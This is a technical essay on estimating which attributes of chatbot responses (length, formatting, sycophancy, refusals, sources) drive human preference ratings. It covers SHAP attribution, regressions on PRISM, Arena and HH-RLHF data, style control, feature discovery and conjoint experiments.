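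Now suppose we do score completeness, but imperfectly. A judge reports $W = C + e$, where the error $e$ has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. At this level of noise, the scores of two independent judges would have a correlation of 0.5. We fit the rating as $aW + bL$. Least squares chooses weights that leave an error uncorrelated with either input, which gives two equations:

$$\text{Cov}(W, C) = a\,\text{Var}(W) + b\,\text{Cov}(W, L) \;\Rightarrow\; 1 = 2a + 0.8b$$

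$$\text{Cov}(L, C) = a\,\text{Cov}(W, L) + b\,\text{Var}(L) \;\Rightarrow\; 0.8 = 0.8a + b$$

The second equation gives $b = 0.8 - 0.8a$. Substituting this into the first gives $0.36 = 1.36a$, so $a \approx 0.26$ and $b \approx 0.59$. If the judge scores our response correctly, at $W = 1$, these weights are also the response's interventional SHAP values. Length gets more than twice the credit of completeness, although completeness is on the list and length has no effect on anyone. A ranking by average absolute SHAP value would also put length first, at 0.47 against 0.30 for completeness.

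Adding length improves the regression's predictions because length is a second, indirect measurement of completeness, which makes up for some of the judge's errors. The judge's noisy score alone explains 50% of the variation in ratings, and adding length raises this to 74%. A researcher who checked the model on new responses from the same source would see the improvement and might reasonably conclude that length belongs in the model, which is correct if the model is only used for prediction.

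Both the noise and the correlation are necessary for this. If length and completeness were uncorrelated, the noise would halve the weight on the completeness score, but length would still get nothing. For noise of variance $s^2$, the weights are

$$a = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}, \qquad b = \frac{\rho\, s^2}{1-\rho^2+s^2}$$

Better scoring therefore helps. Averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the noise variance to 0.25, which raises the weight on completeness to 0.59 and lowers the weight on length to 0.33. Ten such judges would bring the weights to 0.78 and 0.17. But averaging can't remove errors that the judges share, and language models used as judges may well share some. For example, if they all overrate the completeness of long answers, the average will too. Collecting more ratings won't help either, because the figures of 0.26 and 0.59 are already for unlimited data.

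An attribute can also get misleading negative credit. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a measurement depends on both diabetes and another variable, $C$. When a model predicts diabetes from the measurement and $C$, high values of $C$ offer an alternative explanation for a high measurement, so they get negative SHAP values, as if they made diabetes less likely.

Something similar could happen in preference research if people rate a response's helpfulness after choosing it. If the rating reflects both how much they liked the response and how long it was, a model that predicts the choice from the rating and length could penalise length even though nobody dislikes long answers.

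In each of these cases, SHAP can describe the model perfectly even though the model misrepresents why people chose as they did. Switching from conditional to interventional SHAP corrects only the description of the model. To draw a conclusion about people, a researcher also has to argue that the model includes every attribute that affects their choices and is correlated with the listed attributes, that the scores are accurate, and that none of the inputs is a consequence of the choice.

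### Too few cases that separate the attributes

If a researcher meets all those conditions, so that completeness is on the list and has accurate scores, regression would find the right weights given enough ratings, but correlation increases the number needed. If ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to either attribute, and the two attributes have correlation $\rho$, it takes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many ratings to estimate the separate effect of completeness as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. That is about 2.8 times as many at a correlation of 0.8, and 5.3 times as many at 0.9.

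The UltraFeedback experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shows that correlated attributes can reduce the accuracy of a reward model that takes the response text as input. When truthfulness and instruction-following had a training correlation of 0.6, about the same as in the full dataset, the model ranked 67.8% of new pairs from the same source correctly. Accuracy dropped to 59.7% when the correlation was reversed.

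Training correlation explains only part of that 8.1-point gap, because models trained with no correlation were already 4.8 points less accurate on reversed pairs than on similar pairs. Reversed pairs may simply be harder, since strength on one attribute and weakness on the other leave the two responses with similar totals. Compared with training at zero correlation, accuracy on reversed pairs was 2.5 points lower at a correlation of 0.3 and 4.8 points lower at 0.6. Accuracy on similar pairs fell by only 1.5 points between zero and 0.6.

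Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability. Their training data contained some pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, so a model could learn each attribute's weight from a large enough dataset. By the formula given earlier, about 30% of pairs are like this at a correlation of 0.6. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no such pairs, and no amount of data could separate the two attributes.

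A developer with a correlated dataset can therefore make progress by collecting more data, especially pairs in which the attributes don't vary together. More data of the same kind won't make up for an unmeasured attribute or remove the confounding that arises when users write their own prompts.

### Withholding the top-ranked attributes

One way to check a Shapley ranking is to remove the top-ranked attributes and see what changes. Suchecki and Florès (2026) did this in *Answering the persona, not the person* with synthetic survey respondents, which are language models that answer questions as if they were a particular person. They described 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey using 31 attributes, including country, age, education and personal values. Two language models then answered 15 attitude questions in the role of each participant.

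To find out which attributes shaped the answers, they fitted a regression for each question and used Shapley values to divide the variance it explained among the attributes. SHAP applies the same principle to a single prediction, whereas this method applies it to the regression's fit over all respondents. For example, when GPT-5-mini answered a question about personal responsibility for climate change, the method attributed 62% of the explained variance to the importance of caring for nature.

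Suchecki and Florès describe this ranking as observational, since correlated attributes can share credit and a high share doesn't prove that the model uses the attribute. So for 1,000 of the participants, they withheld the three top-ranked attributes for each question and had GPT-5-mini answer again. In one condition they deleted the three lines from the description. In another they kept the lines but replaced the values with "not recorded", to check that any change wasn't just due to a shorter prompt.

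The top-ranked attributes affected the answers, and deleting their lines had about the same effect as blanking their values. With the lines deleted, 52.9% of answers changed, and with the values blanked, 54.3% did. GPT-5-mini gives a different answer about 29.5% of the time even when the prompt is identical, so withholding the attributes changed many answers that would otherwise have stayed the same. The variance explained by the description, as a fraction of the variance in real people's answers, fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and 0.219 with blanking.

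However, the three withheld attributes' share of the credit poorly predicted how much withholding them changed the explained variance. On the question of whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders, they had 63% of the credit, and withholding them removed about 90% of the explained variance. On the question of whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, they had 40% of the credit, but the explained variance rose by 26% when they were deleted and by 18% when they were blanked. It also rose for two other questions.

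GPT-5-mini seems to have put more weight on the 28 remaining attributes. On their own, they could account for only 0.184 of the variance when the model had the full description, but 0.230 after the deletion. In an earlier run that removed only the top attribute, the second-ranked attribute became the strongest predictor for 13 of the 15 questions. Shapley values can't reveal this kind of substitution because they describe answers the model gave when the description included every attribute.

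The test has limits even as a check on the ranking. Suchecki and Florès had no condition that withheld three low-ranked attributes, so the main experiment shows that the top three matter, but not that they matter more than the others. They also ran it on only one model. Finally, withholding a value doesn't show what changing it would do, such as how the answer would differ if someone's income were higher.

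They had also applied the Shapley decomposition to the real participants' answers, where country received the largest share of the credit (32%) for the question about climate responsibility. That result can only be observational, because researchers can't remove a real person's country the way they can delete it from a prompt.

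## How much can statistical controls recover from existing preference data?

Researchers can't remove an attribute from a response that someone has already judged, but they can adjust for other differences between the two responses and see how much of the preference is still associated with the attribute. They usually do this with a regression on the differences within each pair. Its coefficients are easier to interpret than SHAP values because each one estimates how the choice changes with one attribute while the other attributes in the regression stay the same.

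### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Suppose a person's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has one part that depends only on the prompt and the person, and another that is a weighted sum of the response's attributes:

$$r(x,y) = h(x) + \sum_k \beta_k z_k(y)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice depends on the difference between two scores, so $h(x)$ cancels:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\big[z_k(A) - z_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

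Both answers in a pair respond to the same question and are judged by the same rater, so comparing them removes anything that raises or lowers both scores equally. If people rated single responses instead, and easy questions tended to get short answers and high ratings, short answers would look popular even if length had no effect on the ratings.

Two problems remain. The weights may depend on the prompt or the person; conciseness, for example, may have a different weight in summaries than in creative writing. The two responses may also differ in ways that nobody listed.

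Chen and colleagues applied this approach to ratings. In PRISM, up to four of 21 language models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer. The regression covers 29,347 responses and gives every conversation its own baseline, so it compares only answers to the same prompt rated by the same person. Each standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the figure given earlier. The coefficients were 3.69 points for similarity in meaning to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers.

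The regression also gives each language model its own baseline. Otherwise, a model that wrote long answers and was also unusually accurate would make people's preference for length look stronger than it is. But a baseline captures only a model's average quality. If the model writes more on questions it knows more about, its longer answers will also be its better ones, and the regression will still attribute some of the effect of quality to length.

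PRISM allows a closer comparison, because in later turns participants rated two answers from the same model. In those turns, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with a rating only 1.84 points higher. Later turns may differ from first turns in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to confounding. But the smaller figure is probably the better starting point for estimating how longer answers would affect a particular assistant's ratings.

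### Is length a confounder or part of the effect?

Almost every study of preference data adjusts for length, but whether it should depends on the attribute. For example, making a phrase bold adds no words, but chatbots that use bold text may also write longer answers. If people like longer answers, bold text will look more popular than it is, and adjusting for length removes this confounding.

Detail is different because a writer usually adds it by adding words. Suppose each word of detail adds 0.05 points to a rating and each word of padding adds 0.03, since people like long answers but like informative ones more. Write $D$ for words of detail, $P$ for words of padding and $L = D + P$ for total length. Then

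$$\text{rating} = 0.05D + 0.03P = 0.02D + 0.03L$$

A regression on detail and length finds the weights on the right. It gives detail a coefficient of 0.02, although adding a word of detail raises the rating by 0.05. The coefficient measures the effect of replacing a word of padding with a word of detail, because when length is held fixed, more detail means less padding. If people disliked padding, and each word of it lowered the rating by 0.02, the same regression would give detail a coefficient of 0.07, which is more than the effect of adding a word of detail.

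Leaving length out doesn't solve the problem. Suppose detailed answers tend to have more padding, say half a word for every word of detail. A regression on detail alone then gives $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.03 = 0.065$, while the regression that includes length gives 0.02. The actual effect of adding a word of detail is 0.05. To recover it, we could adjust for padding instead of total length, or add the two coefficients from the regression that includes length ($0.02 + 0.03$). Adding the coefficients works here only because the example has no other attributes that could distort the coefficient on length.

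A developer therefore has to decide which change they care about before choosing the controls. If they plan to train an assistant to give more detail and will accept longer answers, they need the effect of detail with the extra words included, but if they have a fixed word limit, they need the effect at constant length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The same choice affects a public ranking of language models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model has a single strength, $\beta$. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, added differences in style to the formula:

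$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The style features are the numbers of tokens (words or pieces of words), Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalisation, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02.

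LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of controls:

| Style features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Between two equally strong models, a one-unit increase in the length measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Controlling for length reduces the coefficient for bold text by two thirds, and for the reason given above, this looks like the removal of confounding. The coefficient for lists falls even more, but the control may be removing part of the real effect of lists if writing a list leads a model to add more items.

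With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS calls the adjusted ranking a first step towards separating style from substance, but says the analysis is observational and gives a case it can't handle. When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer gets longer and may also get better. Style control then attributes part of the improvement to length, which lowers the model's estimated strength.

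In 2025, Arena added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified on a scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The data company Scale AI runs a rival ranking, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists loading time as a control, along with length and Markdown.

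Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more controls, for votes from ordinary chats. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of these chats into contests between two randomly sampled models. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The position effect is easier to interpret causally than any effect of length. If the site also decides at random which answer goes on the left, the left-hand answers are no better on average, so position itself must cause the advantage. For the company effect, we still don't know which attribute of the answers users were responding to. It could be a familiar style or a better fit with the earlier turns.

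### Labelling two dozen attributes at once

Style control adjusts for the attributes of responses in order to estimate the models' strengths. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the attributes themselves. They suspected that people favor sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear. Later researchers used their analysis as a template.

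The researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Claude 2 suggested possible attributes, and the researchers merged similar ones into a list of 24 (the main text counts 23). The attributes included being truthful, empathetic, funny, or in agreement with beliefs the user had stated. For each attribute, GPT-4 read the conversation and both responses and decided which response had more of it, or whether they were about equal. The researchers scored these answers as +1, −1 or 0 and used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate a weight for each attribute, starting from the assumption that most weights were close to zero.

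Agreeing with the user's beliefs and biases was one of the strongest predictors of the choice, and truthfulness also helped. No single attribute changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, compared with roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

That accuracy doesn't show that the list is complete, because a listed attribute can stand in for a missing one, as length did for completeness in the previous section.

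Sharma and colleagues checked whether their attributes were too closely correlated to separate. When two attributes nearly always occur together, a high weight on the first and a low weight on the second can fit the data about as well as the reverse, so the estimates of the two weights become negatively correlated. This correlation was stronger than −0.3 for only one pair of attributes, agreement with beliefs the user had stated and agreement with beliefs the user had implied, so the researchers reported their combined effect. They also repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and the main pattern held. These checks support the claim that 15,000 pairs of responses were enough to tell the listed attributes apart, but they don't cover attributes outside the list.

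"All else equal" is also a problem here because the list includes judgments such as engaging, friendly, persuasive and well written. If a user finds a response more engaging because it agrees with them, holding engagement fixed removes part of the effect of agreement, just as holding length fixed removed part of the effect of detail. So the effect of sycophancy in these data could be larger than the regression estimate, or smaller if an unlisted attribute inflates that estimate.

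### Finding attributes that nobody listed

Movva and colleagues tried to avoid relying on a list. Their method, What's In My Human Feedback, works in three steps.

First, an OpenAI embedding model turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's vector from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each of these differences from a few active features, about four out of 32 for each pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature. The training data doesn't include people's choices, so the network finds common differences between responses, whether or not people care about them.

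Second, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then uses this description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. The features that remain are the dataset's measurable preferences.

The third step brings in the choices to find the expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people chose. For each feature $z_j$, the researchers fit

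$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

where $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. They then convert the coefficient into a change in the chance of winning at constant length.

This regression has one feature and one control, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of other features that tend to accompany it. It is somewhat reassuring that when the researchers put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 still predicted choices. But they say they can't be sure the features causally affect people's preferences.

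They applied the method to seven datasets: Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tülu 3 mixture. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so the results provide little evidence about how much people value correctness. The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A few describable attributes can account for most of what is predictable about Arena votes, but much of what predicts choices in HH-RLHF is harder to describe.

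People preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting across the datasets. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. Most other preferences were specific to a dataset, and some conflicted. Refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 points on Arena, whereas going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF.

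The 31-point Arena result compares refusals with answers of equal length. A refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces, and being short is part of what makes it unsatisfying, so the result may understate the effect of a typical refusal. It also doesn't show whether voters disliked being refused or wanted the content. Movva and colleagues tested this for a related feature, the avoidance of sexual descriptions, which lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. The effect didn't change when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, about 9% of the data, so some voters seem to have wanted the content itself.

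A reward model trained on the original Arena data got 8.9% of the safety questions right on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would get 25%. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model. It then got 46.2% right, with no significant loss on the benchmark's other questions.

The researchers changed the labels and observed the result, so this was an experiment. It shows that the choices in those pairs were making the reward model less safe, which is what a developer needs to know when cleaning a dataset. It doesn't show that the voters were reacting to refusal, because the relabelling would have had the same effect if they had been reacting to something else in those pairs.

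### When people write their own prompts

Confounding can come from the people who judge responses, as well as from the many ways responses differ. Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't prevent confounding from the judges.

The medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar see more jargon than other users and like it more. Suppose that experts are 10% of users and choose the answer with jargon 70% of the time, while other users choose it 40% of the time. If everyone judged the same pairs, jargon would win $0.1 \times 70\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 43\%$ of the time. But users judge answers to their own prompts. Suppose that 60% of experts' prompts produce a pair in which only one answer has jargon, compared with 5% of other users' prompts. Experts then supply 57% of such pairs, and jargon also wins 57% of them. The dataset shows a preference for jargon that most users don't have, even though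 each comparison was made by one person between two answers to the same prompt.

If the developer knows which users are experts, they can correct the problem by estimating the effect separately for experts and other users, then weighting each estimate by that group's share of users. This assumes that other users would judge the rest of the jargon-filled answers much as they judged the few they saw. The method fails completely if either group never saw a jargon-filled answer.

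Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the HH-RLHF dataset to study how badly this can go wrong. In that dataset, the labeller's objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, always matched the type of prompt. An earlier research team had added synthetic labels for which response in each pair would be preferred under the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary the share of training pairs in which the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%.

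They compared three reward models, all of which were told the labeller's objective. The basic one took the objective as an extra input. The second learned one representation of the text and had separate outputs for the two objectives. The third added a penalty whenever the objective could be guessed from the representation, which discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. On mismatched pairs, the second model did better than the first, and the third did better still. All three improved as the training data included more mismatched pairs. With none, they did little better than guessing, so a better model can make more use of a small overlap between groups but can't make up for having no overlap.

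The experiment was also easier than real life, since developers seldom know what a user was trying to achieve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographics and earlier conversations.

The effect of tone on Arena votes may depend on the prompt. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarding chatbots that provide it. A regression that gives tone the same weight for every prompt would combine these users' preferences with those of people who want, for example, help with their taxes.

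### Asking people what they want

Another way to find out what people prefer is to ask them, as PRISM's organisers did before participants rated any responses. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said an attribute mattered more to them also gave it more weight in their ratings.

The effect of people's stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each attribute. They first used properties of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for being factual and informative. With these measures, placing an attribute one standard deviation higher among one's priorities raised its weight by an average of only 0.09 points (standard error 0.08). When they instead measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the language model that wrote the response, the effect was 0.93 points (standard error 0.23). It fell to −0.06 when they deliberately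 matched each priority with the wrong attribute.

The stated priorities are therefore informative, and researchers who relied only on text measures would have wrongly concluded that people don't know what they want. However, the second measure describes a whole language model rather than a particular response. People who prioritise safety may give higher ratings to models that others find safe, but a developer can't learn from this which attribute of the text makes those models seem safe.

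Some participants mentioned length in their written comments without being asked about it. Those who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, by 0.78 points per standard deviation of such requests. The relationship also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining a rating they had just given. The seven stated priorities, taken relative to one another, didn't predict the weight on length. A developer who wants to know about length will probably learn more by asking about length than by asking about helpfulness.

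People's reasons for a particular choice are harder to use. Participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite response, and these ratings closely followed how well they thought the response did on that attribute (a standardised coefficient of 0.55). The ratings were only weakly related to the matching text measure (0.03) and to length (0.045). Since people gave both ratings after the conversation, they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Written explanations in Community Alignment were somewhat more useful. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of them with the features found by their method, and 60% matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of responses, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

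### How strong would an unmeasured attribute have to be?

Researchers can't prove from existing choices that a regression includes every attribute that matters, but they can calculate how strong a missing attribute would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a linear regression omits an attribute that adds $\gamma$ points to the rating per standard deviation. If that attribute rises by $\delta$ standard deviations for each standard deviation of length, with the other controls held fixed, omitting it adds $\gamma\delta$ to the coefficient on length.

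If $\delta$ is 0.5, a missing attribute would need to be worth $5.56/0.5 \approx 11$ points to explain the whole 5.56-point effect of length in PRISM. That is three times as much as similarity to the prompt, the strongest of the text measures designed to match the survey's attributes. Such an attribute is still possible, because the regression explains only 25.6% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and most of that comes from which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Chen and colleagues have no direct measure of whether an answer was correct or complete, and a rater could easily care about either one three times as much as about similarity in wording and topic. Explaining half the effect would take only 5.6 points. We can reasonably conclude that length, or something that comes with it, matters to these raters, but not that padding an answer would gain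 5.56 points.

Sharma and colleagues used a different check, which relied on their measured attributes to estimate how much a missing one could matter. They hid one attribute, re-estimated the weights of the others, and repeated this for different attributes. The weights changed, and authoritativeness sometimes overtook agreement with the user's beliefs, but agreement stayed among the strongest predictors. This suggests that agreement would remain a strong predictor if the list were missing an attribute about as influential as the listed ones and about as correlated with them. A more influential attribute could still overturn the finding. Length is the obvious candidate, since the list includes questions about conciseness and thoroughness but no word count.

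The most credible estimates come from data in which the responses differed almost by chance. When one language model answers the same prompt twice, the answers differ because of random sampling, so neither the user's identity nor the model's average quality can explain why people prefer the longer one. The estimate of 1.84 points from PRISM's later turns is therefore more credible than the 5.56 from its first turns. But random sampling changes the whole answer, and the longer of two samples may also be more complete. Separating the effect of length from that of completeness requires varying length independently of everything else. LMSYS reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown.

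## How does a conjoint experiment identify the effect of each attribute?

A conjoint experiment sets several attributes of each option at random, so that long answers, for example, are no more likely to be complete than short ones. Marketing researchers have used conjoint methods since the early 1970s to learn which product features matter to customers. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, adapted these methods for political science and worked out which causal effects conjoint experiments can measure without assuming anything about how people choose.

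### Choosing between random profiles

In one of their experiments, 311 Americans chose between imaginary presidential candidates. Each profile described a candidate by eight attributes, such as age, religion, education and profession. Six of the attributes had six levels and the other two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. A computer drew the level of each attribute at random, with equal probabilities and independently of the other attributes. Respondents saw two profiles side by side in a table, chose one, rated both from one to seven, and then did the same for five more pairs.

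They judged 3,466 profiles, less than 2% of the possible ones, so we can't learn much about any particular candidate. But each level appeared hundreds of times, with a different mix of other levels each time, so we can estimate its average effect.

Hainmueller and colleagues contrast this design with an earlier experiment in which people read versions of a news article that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Any of the three could therefore explain a difference in readers' reactions. Similarly, if people prefer an answer that is long, complete and formatted as a list, any of those attributes could explain the preference. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one attribute at a time, but then they need a new experiment for every attribute, and people may react differently to an attribute when they have nothing else to weigh it against.

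### What the AMCE averages

Write $Y_i(t, U; V)$ for the choice person $i$ would make about a profile that has level $t$ on the attribute of interest. It is 1 if the person would choose the profile and 0 if not. $U$ stands for the profile's other attributes and $V$ for all the attributes of its rival. The average marginal component effect of level $t_1$ compared with level $t_0$ is

$$\text{AMCE}(t_1, t_0) = E\big[\,Y_i(t_1, U; V) - Y_i(t_0, U; V)\,\big]$$

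where the average is over people and over the random draws of $U$ and $V$. In words, we take a response with random attributes and a random rival, and ask how much more often people would choose the response if it cited a source than if it didn't. The rival may cite a source too. The answer can depend on how often each combination of the other attributes occurs, and Hainmueller and colleagues recommend making all combinations equally likely unless there is a good reason not to.

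In the candidate experiment, being a Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points (AMCE = −0.14, standard error = 0.03), averaged over the candidates' other attributes, such as age and profession.

An average like this can hide differences. In a second experiment, respondents chose which of two immigrants the United States should admit. Being a doctor rather than a janitor raised an immigrant's chances by 22 points if the immigrant had no plans to look for work, but by only 7 points if the immigrant already had a contract with an employer. To measure this difference, researchers calculate the AMCE of profession separately for each level of job plans and subtract one from the other. The result, called an average component interaction effect, is harder to estimate than an AMCE. Here both figures had standard errors of 6 points, so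 chance could account for much of the gap.

### Why comparing two averages is enough

We observe only one of the two terms in the definition for each choice, but randomisation lets us estimate the average of each term from different responses. For the responses that cite a source,

$$E[Y \mid T = t_1] = E[Y_i(t_1, U; V) \mid T = t_1] = E[Y_i(t_1, U; V)]$$

The left-hand side is the share of source-citing responses that people chose. The first equality holds because the choice we observe is the one the person would make between this response and this rival. The second holds because a random draw decided which responses cite a source, so those responses have, on average, the same other attributes, rivals and judges as the rest. The same argument applies to $t_0$, and subtracting gives the AMCE. In existing preference data, confounding can make the second equality fail.

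The estimator is therefore a difference between two averages. A regression of the choice on an indicator for the attribute gives the same number. Researchers usually include indicators for all the attributes, which gives every AMCE at once and can make the estimates more precise. The attributes are uncorrelated by design, unlike in the Arena data, so adding or dropping one changes the other coefficients only by chance.

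Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that the regression's coefficients equal the AMCEs even if the effect of one attribute depends on another. This holds because the attributes are randomised independently, so the regression doesn't need a model of preferences, such as one in which people add up the attributes.

Random assignment also helps with the problem of noisy scores. In the earlier example, length appeared to have an effect that was due to completeness, because the two were correlated and a judge had measured completeness badly. Here the researcher sets the intended level of completeness and therefore knows it. If the writer sometimes misses that level, the estimated effect of completeness shrinks, but the difference isn't attributed to length as long as the writer's mistakes don't also change the length.

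### Four hundred pairs

Suppose people judge 400 pairs of responses, and each of the 800 responses has a 50% chance of citing a source. Exactly 400 do. People choose 232 of these and 168 of the 400 that don't, so the AMCE is

$$\frac{232}{400} - \frac{168}{400} = 0.58 - 0.42 = 0.16$$

Now sort the pairs by how many of their responses cite a source. With independent draws, we expect both to cite one in a quarter of the pairs, neither in another quarter, and only one in the remaining half:

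| Which responses cite a source | Pairs | Citing responses chosen | Other responses chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only one | 200 | 132 | 68 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 232 | 168 |

Where only one response cites a source, that response wins 132 times out of 200, or 66% of the time. The AMCE is 0.16 because it measures how much adding a source changes a response's chance of winning. If sources didn't matter, the win rate would be 50% and the AMCE would be zero. Adding a source to a response raises its chance of winning from 50% to 66% if the rival has no source, and from 34% to 50% if the rival has one, an increase of 16 points either way.

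The simple link between the two figures holds only for attributes with two levels. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, gives the general relationship. When two profiles have the same level of an attribute, one of them must win, so that level wins exactly half the time whatever people prefer. If the attribute has $k$ equally likely levels, then

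$$\text{AMCE}(t_1, t_0) = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\big(w_1 - w_0\big)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the win rates of the two levels against profiles with a different level. In our example, this gives $0.5 \times (0.66 - 0.34) = 0.16$. If an attribute had four levels, and its best and worst levels also won 66% and 34% of such contests, the AMCE would be 0.24.

Ranking attributes by their AMCEs is therefore risky. An AMCE can be at most 0.5 for an attribute with two levels and 0.75 for one with four, so an attribute can seem more important just because the researcher gave it more levels. Ganter argues that the AMCE suits questions about which profiles get selected, and that researchers who want to describe preferences should use a measure that leaves out pairs in which both profiles have the same level of the attribute. For AI responses, I would report both the AMCE and the win rate, since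 the table above takes little work to produce.

### Comparing responses that are otherwise equal

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a different AMCE for pairs of responses. They compare a response that has attribute $k$ with one that lacks it, when both have the same levels $z$ of all the other attributes:

$$\int E\big[\,L(Z^k = 1,\; Z'^k = 0,\; Z^{-k} = Z'^{-k} = z)\,\big]\, m(z)\, dz$$

$Z$ and $Z'$ are the attributes of the two responses, and $L$ is 1 if the person would choose the response with the attribute. The researcher chooses the weights $m(z)$, which can be equal for all combinations or match how often each combination occurs in the data.

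This is a probability of winning, so 0.5 means that the attribute has no effect, whereas 0.5 is the largest possible effect for the usual AMCE of an attribute with two levels. Readers of a reported "AMCE" therefore have to check which definition the researchers used.

The 66% in our example isn't quite this quantity, because the two responses could also differ in other ways. Suppose the experiment randomises correctness too. Among the 200 pairs where only one response cites a source, the two responses are equally correct in half. In a quarter, the citing response is the only correct one, and in the last quarter it is the only incorrect one. If it wins 72%, 95% and 25% of these contests, then overall it wins

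$$0.5 \times 72\% + 0.25 \times 95\% + 0.25 \times 25\% = 66\%$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's measure would be 0.72, because it uses only the pairs in which the responses are equally correct. This is further from 0.5 than a measure that includes the other pairs, in which people often choose based on correctness, whether or not there is a source.

Their measure estimates whether people would prefer an edited response to the original, which is what a developer editing a response wants to know. The usual AMCE estimates how much more often the edited version would be chosen over other responses of all kinds. Their measure needs pairs that match on every other attribute, and an ordinary conjoint experiment yields few of them. With five other attributes of two levels each, the two responses match on all five in only one pair in 32. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend instead writing pairs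 that differ in a single attribute. Every pair is then informative about that attribute, but people may well give it more weight when nothing else differs.

Unlike an analysis of existing data, an experiment doesn't need a complete list of the relevant attributes to estimate the effects of the ones it randomises.

### Checking the assumptions

Both steps of the argument for comparing averages rest on assumptions, and Hainmueller and colleagues propose a way to check each one.

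Researchers assume that a person's choice in one task doesn't depend on the profiles in other tasks, or on how many tasks the person has done. This could easily fail with AI responses. Someone who catches a factual error in the second pair may read the third more suspiciously, and someone who has just seen a response with a source may notice when the next one has none. To check, researchers estimate the AMCEs separately for each task and test whether they differ. In the immigration experiment, needing an interpreter rather than speaking fluent English lowered an immigrant's chances of being chosen by 13 to 19 percentage points across the five tasks, and differences this large would often arise by chance ($p \approx 0.52$). If the effects change, researchers can still use each person's first task, but they lose most of their data.

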